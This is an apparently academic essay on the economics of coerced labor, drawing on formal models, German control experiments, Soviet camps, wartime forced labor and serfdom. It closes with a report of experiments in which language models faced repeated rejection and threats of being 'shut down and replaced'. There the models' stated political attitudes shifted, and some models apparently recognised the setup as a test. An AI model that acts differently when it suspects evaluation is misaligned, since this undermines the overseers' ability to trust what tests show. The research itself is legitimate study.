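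In an invented example, a worker succeeds 75% of the time with hard effort and 50% of the time with ordinary effort. Hard effort is as unpleasant as losing 20 points, and ordinary effort as losing 10. To make the extra effort worthwhile, success has to be worth 40 points more than failure, since a 25% higher chance of gaining 40 points offsets the extra 10 points of unpleasantness (¼ × 40 = 10). The table shows the cheapest way to create that gap if inflicting pain costs the employer nothing. The worker's alternative to the job is zero if it means no work and no pay, and negative if it is worse than that, such as going hungry.

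| Worker's alternative | Pay after success | Pain after failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0 |
| 0 | 30 | 10 |
| −20 | 10 | 30 |
| −30 | 0 | 40 |

The worker tries equally hard in every row. As the worker's alternative gets worse, the employer pays less and inflicts more pain, because a desperate worker will put up with more before leaving.

Chwe used this logic to explain why employers beat child workers but not adults during the Industrial Revolution. Beber and Blattman (2013), in *The Logic of Child Soldiering and Coercion*, summarize his argument that adults with good alternatives would have run away, while children had nowhere better to go. Adults could also hit back, which might explain the same pattern. Beber and Blattman extended the model to rebel armies, whose leaders may lose civilian support or foreign money if they abuse recruits. They found that leaders use more punishment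 when it does them little harm and when recruits have poor alternatives, and that each condition strengthens the other's effect.

In the example, even a worker who always tries hard fails one time in four and gets hurt for it. If employers could see effort perfectly, the threat would be enough and they would never have to carry it out.

In Chwe's model, the employer takes the worker's alternative to the job as given, so the worker never ends up worse off than if they had refused it. That might describe a hungry child who takes a factory job, but not someone the employer has captured or locked in.

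### Force that makes the alternative worse

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, let the employer make refusal itself more painful. The worker chooses an effort *a* between 0 and 1, which is also the probability of success, at a personal cost *c*(*a*). Success produces *x* units of output, which sell at price *P*. The worker earns *w* after a success and suffers a punishment *p* after a failure. Refusing the job would normally be worth *ū*, but the employer can spend money on an amount of force *g*, which lowers the value of refusing to *ū* − *g*. Force here includes guards, confiscated identity papers and courts that favor employers. The worker accepts the job if

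*aw* − (1 − *a*)*p* − *c*(*a*) ≥ *ū* − *g*

The main condition for their results is

*Px* > *ū* + *c*′(0)

A success must be worth more to the employer than the worker's alternative plus the cost of the first bit of effort. When this holds, the employer wants some effort and always uses some force, because Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that the first units of force cost almost nothing. The best contract then pays

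*w* = (1 − *a*)*c*′(*a*) + *c*(*a*) + *ū* − *g*

For a given effort, each extra unit of force lets the employer pay one unit less after a success. Since the employer pays only after successes, the average saving is *a*, the probability of success. A unit of force therefore saves 0.5 on average if the worker succeeds half the time, and 0.75 if the worker succeeds three times in four. Force and effort rise together because force saves more when the employer wants more effort, and it makes more effort worth asking for by making each success cheaper to reward.

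The earlier example can show this if we give it two levels of effort and one available amount of force. A success is now worth 40 points to the employer, and the worker's alternative is worth 0. For 11 points, the employer can buy enough force to lower the alternative to −20. Ordinary effort requires a gap of only 20 points between success and failure.

| | Average output | Pay after success | Pain after failure | Employer's profit | Worker's outcome |
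|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, ordinary effort | 20 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Free, hard effort | 30 | 30 | 10 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Coerced, ordinary effort | 20 | 0 | 20 | 9 | −20 |
| Coerced, hard effort | 30 | 10 | 30 | 11.5 | −20 |

Without force, the employer does best by settling for ordinary effort. Using force at that effort would save 10 points in pay, less than its cost of 11. But force saves 15 points when the worker tries hard, so an employer who can use force pays for it and demands hard effort.

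The employer gains 1.5 points by coercing the worker, who loses 20. Hard effort produces 10 more points of output than ordinary effort, but it is also 10 points more burdensome to the worker, so no gain remains to offset the force used or the pain it causes. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that coercion always lowers the combined welfare of employer and worker in their model, even though it raises effort.

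In the full model, where employers can choose any amount of force and effort, they use less force on workers with better alternatives, even though these workers are more likely to leave. A good alternative makes each success more expensive to reward, so the employer asks for less effort, and force then saves less money. More productive employers use more force, because a success is worth more to them. A coerced worker is therefore better off with a less productive employer, whereas free workers often share in the gains of a more productive one.

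Coerced workers can try hard and still be expensive if guards cost a lot or the work is bad. The idea that coercion raises effort is therefore compatible with Adam Smith's claim about cost in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), quoted by Econlib, that the work of slaves is "in the end the dearest of any." Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model counts only success or failure, which the employer can see, and its workers have no goodwill to lose. In Frey's terms, it includes the disciplining effect but not the crowding effect. The model predicts that coercion increases the work an employer can check, but it does not cover work the employer cannot check.

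The increase in effort also depends on the employer being unable to see effort directly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that an employer who could dictate effort would demand the same amount with or without force, and would use force only to pay less.

### Work that needs care

Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, argued that the best incentive depends on the kind of work. All work takes both effort and care, but digging a ditch takes mostly effort, while pruning a vine takes more care. In his theory, pain can extract effort but spoils careful work, so slaveholders relied on supervision and pain for heavy labor and on ordinary rewards where care mattered. He used the same reasoning to explain why some industrial contracts for free workers use bonuses and others use penalties.

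His argument rests partly on psychology. Fear and anger raise arousal, which can help a person lift or run but makes it harder to concentrate. One of the books he cites reports that no more than a quarter of soldiers under attack managed to fire their rifles. Military historians have since questioned figures of this kind, and combat is a poor model of ordinary work.

Resentful workers can also do damage, and the amount at risk varies between jobs. Fenoaltea estimated that in the American South in 1860, the property a hostile worker could easily ruin was worth about a quarter of the price of an average slave. By his figures, one slave in a Roman vineyard could tend land whose planting and other improvements had cost about five times the slave's price. A Roman vineyard owner therefore had more reason than a Southern slaveholder to avoid antagonizing his slaves.

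Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer another explanation for the same pattern. In their model, workers who become more productive for a coercive employer attract more coercion, so they have a reason not to learn skills that are useful only in that job. If careful work depends on such skills, coercion will work poorly for it even if pain does not affect concentration. People who were skilled before they were coerced could help distinguish the two theories. If Fenoaltea is right, pain will make them clumsy, whereas Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model implies that they can still do careful work under threat, unless they hide what they know.

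Hanes (1996), in *Turnover Cost and the Distribution of Slave Labor in Anglo-America*, argued that employers chose slaves where losing a worker was especially costly, because finding a replacement took time and the work could not wait. This explains why slavery was common in domestic service and ironworks as well as in farming. Cooking, looking after children and working iron all take care, so they are hard to reconcile with the view that slaves worked mainly in jobs that need brute effort. They fit better with Fenoaltea's claim about how slaveholders treated people in those jobs. Canarella and Tomaske (1975), in *The Optimal Utilization of Slaves*, note that industrial slaveholders often combined force with money payments.

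Fenoaltea's categories are also loose enough that a job can be reclassified when the evidence contradicts the theory. Slaves in one group of Colombian mines gained their freedom unusually often, although mining usually looks like heavy labor. Fenoaltea replied that these slaves recovered precious metal from loose deposits, work that required care. He may be right, but a fair test would have people rate how much care each job needs before they know how its workers were treated.

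Modern experiments give Fenoaltea's theory mixed support, though their penalties are very mild. In the lacrosse-picture job, control did the most harm on the hard pictures, but Belot and Schröder's coin sorters may have made fewer mistakes under a harsh fine. A penalty may improve careful work if the employer can count the errors and the worker stays calm enough to avoid them. The theory therefore predicts that as punishment gets harsher, heavy work will keep improving after delicate work has started to get worse.

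### Distrust when everyone is controlled

Free workers may take control as a sign that their employer distrusts them. How much they can learn from it depends on how often employers who trust their workers also use control. Suppose that half of all employers distrust their workers, and that 80 percent of the distrustful ones supervise closely, compared with 20 percent of the others. A worker under close supervision should then put the chance of being distrusted at

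(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If law or custom makes every employer supervise closely, the chance stays at one half, and the worker learns nothing from the supervision. Similarly, workers in Falk and Kosfeld's study minded a minimum less when the experimenters set it than when their employer chose it. A restriction that applies to everyone should therefore not make coerced workers reduce their effort. They should react to differences in treatment, such as an extra guard for one person or an unlocked gate for another.

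Even a clear signal matters only if workers care what the employer thinks. In the esteem explanation, people try hard to impress someone whose good opinion they value, and few coerced workers are likely to value the opinion of the person coercing them. Similarly, low expectations can reduce effort only if workers would feel some guilt about disappointing the employer. Telling coerced workers that the employer thinks highly of them should therefore raise effort less than telling free workers the same thing.

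When everybody works under threat, neither the rules nor other people's visible effort shows how much anyone would do willingly. Workers who want to do what others do would have to learn the norm from each other, perhaps by seeing who slows down when the overseer leaves. The norm explanation therefore predicts that effort on unchecked tasks will be similar within groups of coerced workers who talk to each other but differ between groups, even under identical rules.

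If control makes people think a job must be unpleasant, it should mainly affect new arrivals, because people who have done the job for years already know how unpleasant it is.

### Goodwill and small kindnesses

Workers can withdraw only the goodwill they have, and many coerced workers probably have very little. Making their conditions slightly stricter might therefore reveal no hidden cost, even though the largest one may have come when the coercion began and they lost any wish to help. Researchers could detect that loss by comparing coerced workers with free workers doing the same job, but not by comparing two degrees of coercion.

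A very low starting point might also make small kindnesses more powerful. Canarella and Tomaske modeled how slaveholders combined force with what they called bribes. In a footnote, they suggested that force might make people respond more to small gifts and kind acts, but only where such treatment was an exception. They doubted the effect was large where rewards were a regular part of the system, and left it out of their model.

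Their doubt suggests that kindness is hard to use as a management method. A reward works as an incentive only if people know they will get it for meeting the target, but once they count on it, it no longer looks kind. Uncoerced online workers likewise tried harder after a surprise raise, but not when they were offered the same wage from the start.

The effect of a kindness also depends on what people compare it with. An extra hour of rest may seem generous to someone whose neighbors get none, but insulting to someone who compares it with what a free person has. The first comparison might be more common among people born into a coercive system, and the second among people who remember their freedom. If so, the same small kindness should raise effort more among those born into the system.

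Coerced workers may respond to kindness out of self-interest rather than reciprocity, however. They depend on the employer for food, rest and safety, so they have strong selfish reasons to look grateful and keep the favors coming. Selfish workers would improve only the work the overseer can see, and only while more favors might follow. Workers who are reciprocating would also do better work where the overseer cannot see it, even on their last day under that overseer.

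### When little autonomy is left

Under the autonomy explanation, people dislike the restriction itself, so they may dislike it just as much when it applies to everyone. But the explanation allows two opposite predictions about how someone who has already lost most of their freedom will react to another rule.

One possibility is that coerced workers have little freedom left to lose. A person who already works, eats and sleeps on command may hardly notice one more order. If so, an extra rule should reduce the effort of coerced workers less than that of free workers.

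The last bit of freedom is the most valuable if the value of freedom rises with the logarithm of the number of decisions people can make for themselves. Going from ten decisions to nine then reduces that value by ln(10/9), or about 0.11, while going from two to one reduces it by ln 2, or about 0.69. On this assumption, a free worker would easily put up with a rule that a prisoner finds unbearable. Giving people small choices, such as the order of their tasks, should also improve the work of coerced people more than that of free ones.

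An experiment could test both ideas by adding or removing the same small choice for people with different amounts of freedom. It would also need to vary whether a person or a fixed rule made the change, because someone who loses a last privilege may be reacting to cruelty as well as the loss of choice.

Coercion may also reduce effort by weakening intrinsic motivation. A skilled person forced to do work they used to love has far more interest to lose than someone forced to do a dull job. If loss of interest is the cause, the effort that nobody checks should fall most in jobs that people would enjoy if they were free.

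### Sabotage, flight and feigned incompetence

Resentful workers who have no goodwill to withdraw can still do harm by breaking tools, running away or pretending not to understand an order. But these acts do not prove resentment, because a purely selfish person would sometimes do them too.

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a coerced worker's welfare is *ū* − *g*, where *ū* is the value of the worker's outside option and *g* is the force the employer uses. The employer uses more force when the worker is more productive, so being good at the job makes the worker worse off. Workers do best by learning skills that would help them elsewhere and avoiding those that help only this employer. They may even gain by damaging the employer's equipment, since that makes their effort less valuable and coercion less profitable. A capable person who pretends to be slow might be avoiding a harder task.

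The timing, risks and target of the behavior can help separate selfish motives from resentful ones. Selfish workers would hide their ability before the employer decides how hard to push them, and would stop if the employer could never raise the demands again. They would damage equipment only if they expected easier treatment afterward, and would not care whose property they damaged. Resentful workers would do harm even when it could not improve their own conditions or when they risked punishment. They would probably also choose targets that hurt the person they blame.

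A similar distinction applies to running away, which can come from self-interest or resentment. In the basic model nobody runs away, because the employer chooses a contract that is just good enough to prevent it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also consider workers who can leave after they learn whether the work succeeded. These workers are most tempted to leave after a failure, when punishment is coming, which limits how severely the employer can punish them. A selfish worker should therefore run when escape becomes easier, life elsewhere improves or a beating is near. A resentful worker might run after an unjust punishment is over, even if nothing else has changed.

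In the numerical example, coercion earned the employer only 1.5 points more than free labor. Sabotage that cost an average of 2 points per task would make coercion less profitable than free labor, even if the coerced worker succeeded more often. The employer could spend more on guards to prevent the damage, but that would also use up the gain. Coercion should therefore last longest where output is easy to check, tools are cheap and escape is difficult. Resentful workers can do the most damage where the employer has to leave them unsupervised with expensive equipment.

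## Evidence from people who worked or lived under coercion

No experiment has randomly assigned control to people who truly could not refuse their work, so the predictions about coerced workers have only been tested indirectly. The closest experimental evidence comes from a study of free adults, some of whom had grown up under a coercive state. Historical records describe people who were unfree at the time, but they mostly cover output, wages and prosecutions, which can change for reasons unrelated to goodwill.

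### East and West Germans in the control game

Until 1990, East Germans lived under a government that spied on them, restricted their travel and denied university places to people who did not conform. At work, managers supervised them closely and usually discouraged initiative. In *State Coercion and Control Aversion*, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) asked whether this experience had a lasting effect on how people react to control. In February 2011 they recruited 721 working university graduates from both parts of Germany for ten rounds of the internet game described earlier, with effort from 1 to 10 and a possible minimum of 2 or 3. East and West Germans played together, and the instructions never mentioned the distinction.

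The main analysis covers people who had lived only in the East or only in the West. It separates those born before 1980 from those born in the 1980s, who were at most ten when Germany reunified. The table shows workers' average effort, and the last column shows the indirect effect of requiring 3 on what they gave voluntarily.

| Workers | No minimum | Minimum of 2 | Minimum of 3 | Indirect effect of requiring 3 |
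|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older East Germans | 3.58 | 4.10 | 4.50 | +0.07 |
| Older West Germans | 3.86 | 3.86 | 3.79 | −0.82 |
| Younger East Germans | 3.33 | 3.49 | 3.63 | −0.44 |
| Younger West Germans | 3.07 | 3.28 | 3.57 | −0.47 |

Requiring a minimum effort of 3 raised the effort of older East Germans by almost a full unit but had no effect on that of older West Germans. In both groups, the minimum forced about 0.8 units of extra effort from the least generous workers, so nearly all of the difference between the groups came from West Germans reducing their voluntary effort. In most rounds, 33 percent of older West Germans gave less when controlled, compared with 12 percent of older East Germans. Those who gave less cut their effort by about the same amount in both groups.

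The gap between the older groups is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), while the younger groups hardly differed. A rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that the narrowing between generations is also unlikely to be due to chance when the minimum is 3 (p of about 0.03), but this is less certain when it is 2 (p of about 0.09).

Workers left free gave almost exactly the same amount in both parts of the country, although Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer had also expected East Germans to give less. This counts against the idea that coercion permanently destroys goodwill, though the East Germans had been free for twenty years and were dealing with a stranger, not the state. Workers from both sides expected about seven employers in ten to require 3, so the West Germans were no more surprised by control.

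One possible explanation is the mere-exposure effect, the psychological finding that people come to like or accept what they encounter often. Another is that East Germans who hated control had to hide their feelings, so people growing up around them thought few others minded. Either would make people more tolerant of control without persuading them that it was fair.

Selection could also explain part of the gap. If the East German state kept nonconformists out of university, older East German graduates may already have been unusually tolerant of control. But many of them were young enough to have studied after reunification. People who disliked control most may also have moved west, and the main analysis leaves out anyone who moved. Ten older workers who had moved from East to West behaved like those who had stayed, but ten is too few to settle the question.

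The older groups were also small, with 47 East German and 73 West German workers in the first round and only 25 and 54 in the last. Only four participants received any money, an average of €376 each. Choices with little at stake can exaggerate hidden costs, as the experiment with hypothetical money showed, but this would have affected both East and West Germans. Students in a parallel experiment reacted to control in about the same way whether the researchers paid all of them or only a few.

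### Compulsory measures during the pandemic

Schmelz (2020), in *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*, looked for the same difference in attitudes to real rules. In spring 2020, 4,799 people in Germany rated how far they would agree to follow each of five measures if the government strongly recommended it, and if the government enforced it. The share who agreed less under enforcement ranged from 25 percent for travel limits to 40 percent for a contact-tracing app. For the app, the share who fully agreed fell from 36 to 18 percent under enforcement, and the share most strongly opposed rose from 22 to 41 percent.

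East Germans who were at least 20 when the Berlin Wall fell were less control-averse than West Germans of the same age on every measure except masks. The gap was small, at 13 to 16 percent of a standard deviation. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen East German from this age group would be less control-averse than a randomly chosen West German of the same age group about 54 percent of the time.

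Schmelz points out that East Germans had lived with surveillance, compulsory vaccination and travel restrictions, but not with masks. So they may have got used to particular restrictions without becoming more tolerant of control in general. The results of the game are harder to explain this way, because a required minimum in an online experiment was new to everybody.

People who distrusted the government objected to enforcement more than others did. That fits reciprocity better than esteem, since they have less reason to care what the government thinks of them. People who trusted strangers also objected more, perhaps because they thought enforcement unnecessary. But these are only correlations, and distrust of the government may come with other beliefs about the virus.

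The survey measured agreement, and people can resent a rule and still obey it. Reassuringly, downloads of the app reached about 37 percent of compatible phones within six weeks of its launch, close to the 36 percent of people who had fully agreed to use it voluntarily. Because the app was voluntary, there is no similar check on the answers about enforcement.

The game and the survey also differ on how long the effect lasts. In the game, the gap had disappeared among people who were children at reunification. In the survey, it was smaller among younger people, and Schmelz estimated that it would take three generations to close completely. Parents do pass other attitudes on to their children. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) found that East Germans still wanted more redistribution than West Germans 27 years after reunification, with signs that people born since then had learned this from their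 families.

A population that tolerates control may have other problems. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch found that parts of East Germany that had more government spies later had less trust, lower incomes, more unemployment and fewer self-employed people. An employer there might face less resentment of a strict rule, but the workers would also trust others less.

The results suggest that living under coercion can make people less averse to being controlled. But all of these people were free when they took part, so the results don't indicate how much effort they would have given while being coerced.

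### Food, selection and mobility

In historical records, effort is only one part of what a worker produces:

output = hours × strength × skill × effort

Suppose a camp's output per worker rises by nearly 15 percent in a year when hours stay the same. Better food could have made the workers 5 percent stronger, and the departure of the weakest could have raised average skill by 4 percent. Effort would then have risen by only 5 percent (1.05 × 1.04 × 1.05 ≈ 1.15). Even that 5 percent might come from a better reward rather than a change in goodwill.

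Freedom to move also makes this evidence harder to interpret, because it raises wages or output even if workers feel no differently about their employer. Employers have to pay more to keep people who can leave, and workers can move to jobs that suit them.

A record could show crowding out only if it followed the same people while their food stayed the same, and measured work that the employer neither checked nor rewarded. None of the records below does all of this, so each case can show only which explanations are needed and which are not.

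### Rations and wages in Soviet camps

The Gulag was the administration that ran the Soviet Union's labor camps. Gregory writes in *An Introduction to the Economics of the Gulag* that officials hoped close supervision would make prisoners as productive as free workers, but learned that coercion alone was not enough. Borodkin and Ertz report in *Compensation Versus Coercion in the Soviet GULAG* that 27.4 percent of prisoners failed to meet their output targets in 1951, compared with 10.9 percent of civilians at enterprises under the same ministry.

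This gap is poor evidence of resentment, because many prisoners were ill or hungry and prisoners generally did the heavier jobs. The comparison group was also not fully free. *Coercion versus Motivation*, by Borodkin and Ertz, reports that at Norilsk, an Arctic mining and metalworking complex, only about a fifth of the 25,000 nominally free workers in 1950 were really free. Most of the others were former prisoners, many of whom could not leave the city. Norilsk also received healthier prisoners than other camps, which helps explain why about 5.5 percent of its prisoners died each year in 1942 and 1943, compared with 25 percent across all camps.

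Camps tied food to output from early on. Prisoners who beat their targets ate better, and those who fell short lost part of their ration. This gave prisoners a powerful reason to work, but smaller rations also left them less able to work. Suppose a prisoner who meets 90 percent of the target gets 80 percent of a full ration, and on that food can do only 80 percent of the work. His next ration will be smaller still. Managers knew this could happen and had to be careful with ration cuts. At Norilsk they also took 400 grams of bread out of the basic ration and gave it back as a bonus for good work.

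Before 1950, bonuses came to about 2 rubles a day, and cash mattered little. Managers who needed to save money often paid less than planned. One imprisoned engineer received 100 rubles and better meals for an idea that saved the plant 185,100 rubles. His memoir suggests that he valued the meals more than the money.

In April 1950 the government introduced wages in most camps. The wages were based on civilian pay scales but were lower, and camps deducted the cost of food and clothing. Prisoners at Norilsk kept an average of about 225 rubles a month, roughly 15 percent of what civilians earned in similar jobs. Officials later reported that output per prisoner had risen by 14.3 percent and that fewer prisoners were missing their targets.

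The 14.3 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares the first and second quarters of 1951, and prisoners were already earning wages in both. Outdoor work also gets easier between winter and spring. A better comparison comes from the Vorkuta coal camps, where daily output per worker rose by about 7 percent between the first and second halves of 1950. That comparison is also imperfect, because wages had begun partway through the first half.

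Food could explain much of the gain at Vorkuta. Sales of food in the camp's shops rose from 2.2 million to 11.5 million rubles between the same two periods. The minister who proposed the wages had predicted that prisoners would buy more food and become fit for more work. So even if wages caused the whole gain, it is unclear how much came from prisoners trying harder and how much from them eating better.

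There is little sign that prisoners worked harder out of gratitude for the wages. Planning officials wrote that prisoners now demanded that the authorities fix faults in the pay system, as people do when they are owed money. The same officials reported that some brigades were claiming bonuses for work others had done, so part of the recorded increase may not have happened. Borodkin and Ertz conclude only that wages probably raised productivity somewhat.

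### Shorter sentences for more work

Camps could also reward prisoners with earlier release, which no ordinary employer can offer. Ertz (2003), in *Trading Effort for Freedom*, describes how prisoners earned "workday credits" for exceeding their targets. The secret police chief Lavrenty Beria had the credits abolished in 1939, but the camps brought them back after the war, and by late 1954 they apparently covered every camp. At some construction sites, officials reported that credits had doubled the number of prisoners producing more than 125 percent of the target, to over half of all workers.

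Under the 1948 rules, a prisoner producing between 121 and 135 percent of the target earned one day off the sentence for each day worked. If *c* is the number of credits per working day, the share of the sentence actually served, ignoring days off, is

*q* = 1/(1 + *c*)

One credit a day therefore cuts a ten-year sentence to five years. Without credits, a prisoner who exactly met the target would produce ten years' worth of work. With credits, the same prisoner produces 1.21 times as much per year but for only five years, which comes to about six years' worth. The camp gains at first, because everyone works harder and nobody has left yet, but loses once the early releases begin.

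Ertz calculated that officials who cared only about output would have had to discount the future by more than 50 percent a year to prefer this system. He thought it more likely that they cared about profit. Let *k* be the yearly cost of guarding and feeding a prisoner, measured in years of normal output. Credits raise the profit from this prisoner if

5(1.21 − *k*) > 10(1 − *k*)

which is true when *k* is greater than 0.79. Many camps could barely cover their costs, so a shorter stay by a harder-working prisoner could easily be worth more to them.

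Credits also led prisoners to reveal skills they had been hiding. A camp official wrote that people who had looked for comfortable jobs in offices and storerooms were now asking to do the main work, and complaining that the camp was not using qualifications they had once concealed. This supports the explanation that prisoners feigned incompetence out of self-interest, because they stopped once showing their skills brought an earlier release instead of only harder work.

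The credit system also led the prisoners it motivated to leave sooner. A 1953 report from Norilsk contained complaints that the most skilled prisoners had left during the previous two years and that 80 percent of the new arrivals had no qualifications. Average skill in a camp with credits could therefore fall while individual effort rose, which would hide part of the incentive's effect.

### Faked work and random punishment

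Prisoners also had a word, *tufta* or *tukhta*, for work that existed only on paper or in appearance. John Welsh argues that *tufta* was a form of resistance that arose in response to how the camps audited labor. If he is right, the checking produced the false work, which makes *tufta* the nearest parallel in the camps to a hidden cost of control.

But hunger alone can explain much of this. A prisoner whose dinner depended on a figure in a logbook had a strong reason to falsify it, whatever he felt about the camp. Faked or spoiled work that brought no extra food or rest would be better evidence of resentment, but the camp records do not identify such cases separately.

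The camps also threatened people outside them. VoxEU's *Stalin's no shirking condition* applies Shapiro and Stiglitz's model to the Soviet economy, with the camps replacing unemployment as the punishment for shirking. The threat works only if shirkers are more likely to be punished than hard workers. If shirkers have a 10 percent chance of arrest and hard workers have none, random arrests that add 5 percentage points to both leave the gap at 10 points. They give nobody a reason to try harder, but they make every job worse. The article therefore describes random terror as economically counterproductive, even if workers are selfish.

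### Forced workers in wartime Germany

In *Forced Laborers in Nazi Germany* (2002), Mark Spoerer and Jochen Fleischhacker estimated that about 13.5 million foreigners worked in Germany during the Second World War, most of them under compulsion. They grouped these workers by whether they could leave, whether they had any influence over their conditions, and how likely they were to survive. Some civilians from western Europe could not quit but lived in conditions similar to those of German workers. Concentration camp prisoners had no influence over their conditions and died in enormous numbers.

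The productivity estimates Spoerer collected in a 2001 book broadly follow the same order. Western European civilians often came fairly close to German workers, while concentration camp prisoners commonly managed about half as much or less. This gap does not by itself show that harsher coercion destroys willingness to work, because the people treated most harshly also had the least food, were ill most often and frequently did jobs they had no training for. Starvation alone could account for a gap of this size.

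Later in the war, some employers took food from workers who produced less than average and gave it to those who produced more. Officials called this *Leistungsernährung*, or performance feeding, and Adam Tooze describes it in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006). Like the Soviet rations, it rewarded effort and changed people's strength at the same time. It could even raise the average output of the remaining workers without anyone trying harder, because the weakest became too ill to work or died and were no longer counted.

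Many forced workers surely hated their employers, but neither the productivity gaps nor the effects of performance feeding can show how much that hatred reduced effort.

### When quitting was a crime in Britain

Until 1875, a British worker who left before the end of a contract could go to prison under master and servant law. Courts heard roughly 10,000 prosecutions a year in the law's last two decades. These workers were still freer than serfs or prisoners, because they had usually agreed to take the job.

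In *Coercive Contract Enforcement*, Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman (2013) compared prosecutions with changes in the prices of textiles, iron and coal. Prosecutions rose when prices rose and employers wanted more labor. Employers seem to have used the law to keep workers who could have earned more elsewhere. After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties, wages rose more in counties where there had been more prosecutions.

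Freedom to move explains Naidu and Yuchtman's results without any change in goodwill. Wages rose, and they also began to respond more strongly to changes in the demand for labor, as they would if employers were competing for workers. The rise by itself could also mean that free workers felt better treated and produced more, but Naidu and Yuchtman did not measure effort.

They also found a reason why some workers might have accepted such contracts. In an invented example, one employer offers a steady £47 a year, while others pay £60 in good years and £40 in bad ones. A cautious worker might prefer the steady wage, even though the varying one averages £50. But if workers can leave in every good year, the employer pays £7 more than the others in bad years and can't recover it in good ones, so no employer would make the offer. By punishing workers who left, the law made steady wages possible,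 although at a lower average. Workers who chose such a contract for its security may have resented the law less than those who had no other choice.

### The end of Russian serfdom

Russia freed its serfs in 1861. In *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom*, Andrei Markevich and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2018) compared provinces where serfs had done most of the farming with provinces that had relied more on free peasants. After emancipation, farm productivity and industrial output rose faster where there had been more serfs, though these provinces only partly caught up with the others. Peasants' nutrition also improved.

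Markevich and Zhuravskaya think farming improved quickly mainly because the reform ended a ratchet effect, in which landlords demanded more from serfs who showed that they could produce more. Suppose a serf can raise his harvest by 10 sacks a year through extra work that he would do for as little as 3 sacks. If the landlord then raises his dues by 8 sacks from the second year on, the serf gains 7 sacks in the first year and loses 1 in every year after that. A serf who expects to farm the land for long therefore does better to hide what it can produce. Once the reform fixed what peasants owed, the same extra work would gain him 7 sacks every year.

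This closely matches the prediction that coerced workers hide their ability, which they could do out of self-interest alone. Serfs may also have resented their landlords and farmed better once free of them, but researchers cannot separate the two motives using a province's grain harvest.

The land reform that followed supports the incentive explanation. It gave land to village communes, some of which periodically redistributed it among households. Productivity grew less in those communes, where a family that improved a field might lose it. Freedom to move probably explains less of the early gain than it would in Britain, since communes could still refuse to let their members leave. Better food may have added to the gain in Russia, as it did in the Soviet camps, by making farm workers stronger.

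### Experiments in prisons

Modern prisons are the most obvious place to study people who cannot leave, and a few prison experiments come close to testing how control affects effort. In the 1970s, Michael Milan and John McKee ran a token economy in an Alabama prison. Inmates earned points for chores such as making their beds and spent the points on small privileges. They did more of the chores when the points depended on doing them. This shows that rewards can work on people already under strict control, but the experiment did not assign different degrees of control to different inmates.

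In *Prisoners and Their Dilemma* (2013), Menusch Khadjavi and Andreas Lange measured goodwill directly by having inmates of a German women's prison play a game in which each player could gain by letting the other down. The inmates cooperated at least as often as students did, so imprisonment had evidently not destroyed their willingness to cooperate. But they were playing with one another, not with their guards, and a prisoner who cooperates with other inmates may still do as little as possible in the prison workshop.

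A prison could test the effects of control more directly by removing a rule or a round of inspections from randomly chosen workshops, as the German bakery chain did with its checklists. Food, pay and the chance of early release would stay the same everywhere. The most useful measure would be the quality of work that nobody normally checks. Such a test would make nobody's conditions worse, but it would cover only small changes in control. Prisoners would also need to believe that the results could not affect their release, or they might work harder to look cooperative.

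## Experiments with language models on pay, threats, monitoring and working conditions

Language models make some of these comparisons much easier. An experimenter can give one model the same task hundreds of times and vary only how they treat it in the instructions, without hunger, tiredness or quitting affecting the results. Training fixes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. After that, its answers depend on the text it receives, which consists of the instructions (the prompt) and the record of the session so far. Researchers can therefore study treatment by changing a few sentences, without changing the weights.

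Effort is harder to define for a model than for a person. Researchers have measured it by the points a model gives away in a game, the steps it takes to investigate a fault, and the share of tasks it gets right. Nobody knows whether a model gives up anything by doing these things, as a worker gives up time and comfort. A model also has no wage to spend, so promises of pay and threats of dismissal are usually only words.

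### Rejected work and stated attitudes

One experiment varied several working conditions at once. Hall, Imas and Nguyen (2026), in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The prompt told each model that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and asked it to summarize a technical document according to a set of rules. The researchers varied four things independently:

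- In half of the sessions, the manager accepted the summary quickly and gave clear feedback. In the other half, the manager rejected adequate summaries for five or six rounds without explaining what was wrong.
- Pay was equal, or it was unequal because of performance, a coin flip or favoritism toward a system run by a human.
- The manager was either respectful or curt.
- The prompt either said nothing about consequences or warned that weak workers might be "shut down and replaced."

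Each model then answered a political survey on a scale from 1 to 7. After repeated rejection, all three models were more likely to question the legitimacy of the system, and the largest shift was toward agreeing that society needs radical restructuring. Sonnet's answers were also more supportive of redistribution, labor unions and the idea that AI companies should treat their models fairly. Rude managers, unequal pay and threats of replacement did not greatly change any model's answers.

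The shift in views of the system was between 2 and 5 percent of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points. For Sonnet, this was 0.6 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a medium to large effect. The effect looks large partly because Sonnet gave nearly the same answers every time. If its shift was near the top of that range, its answers had a standard deviation of only about half a point (0.3 ÷ 0.6). Among people whose answers had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same shift would be 0.2 standard deviations.

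It is also unclear which part of the bad treatment mattered, because the sessions with repeated rejection had more rounds of work, more refusals and less explanation than the others. Kala and Lyons found the largest losses among human freelancers whose managers gave no reasons for their decisions, but a model's answers might change in the same way after long, dull work that the manager explained fully.

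Hall and colleagues suggest that the models were playing a role. A model's training text contains many complaints from people with arbitrary bosses, so a model is likely to write a complaint after repeated arbitrary rejections. This doesn't explain why rudeness and threats had so little effect, since people complain about those too. The rejections may have had more effect because they filled most of the session, while a threat took up a sentence or two. Some of the models' writing also suggested that they were treating the situation as a test, which may have affected their answers.

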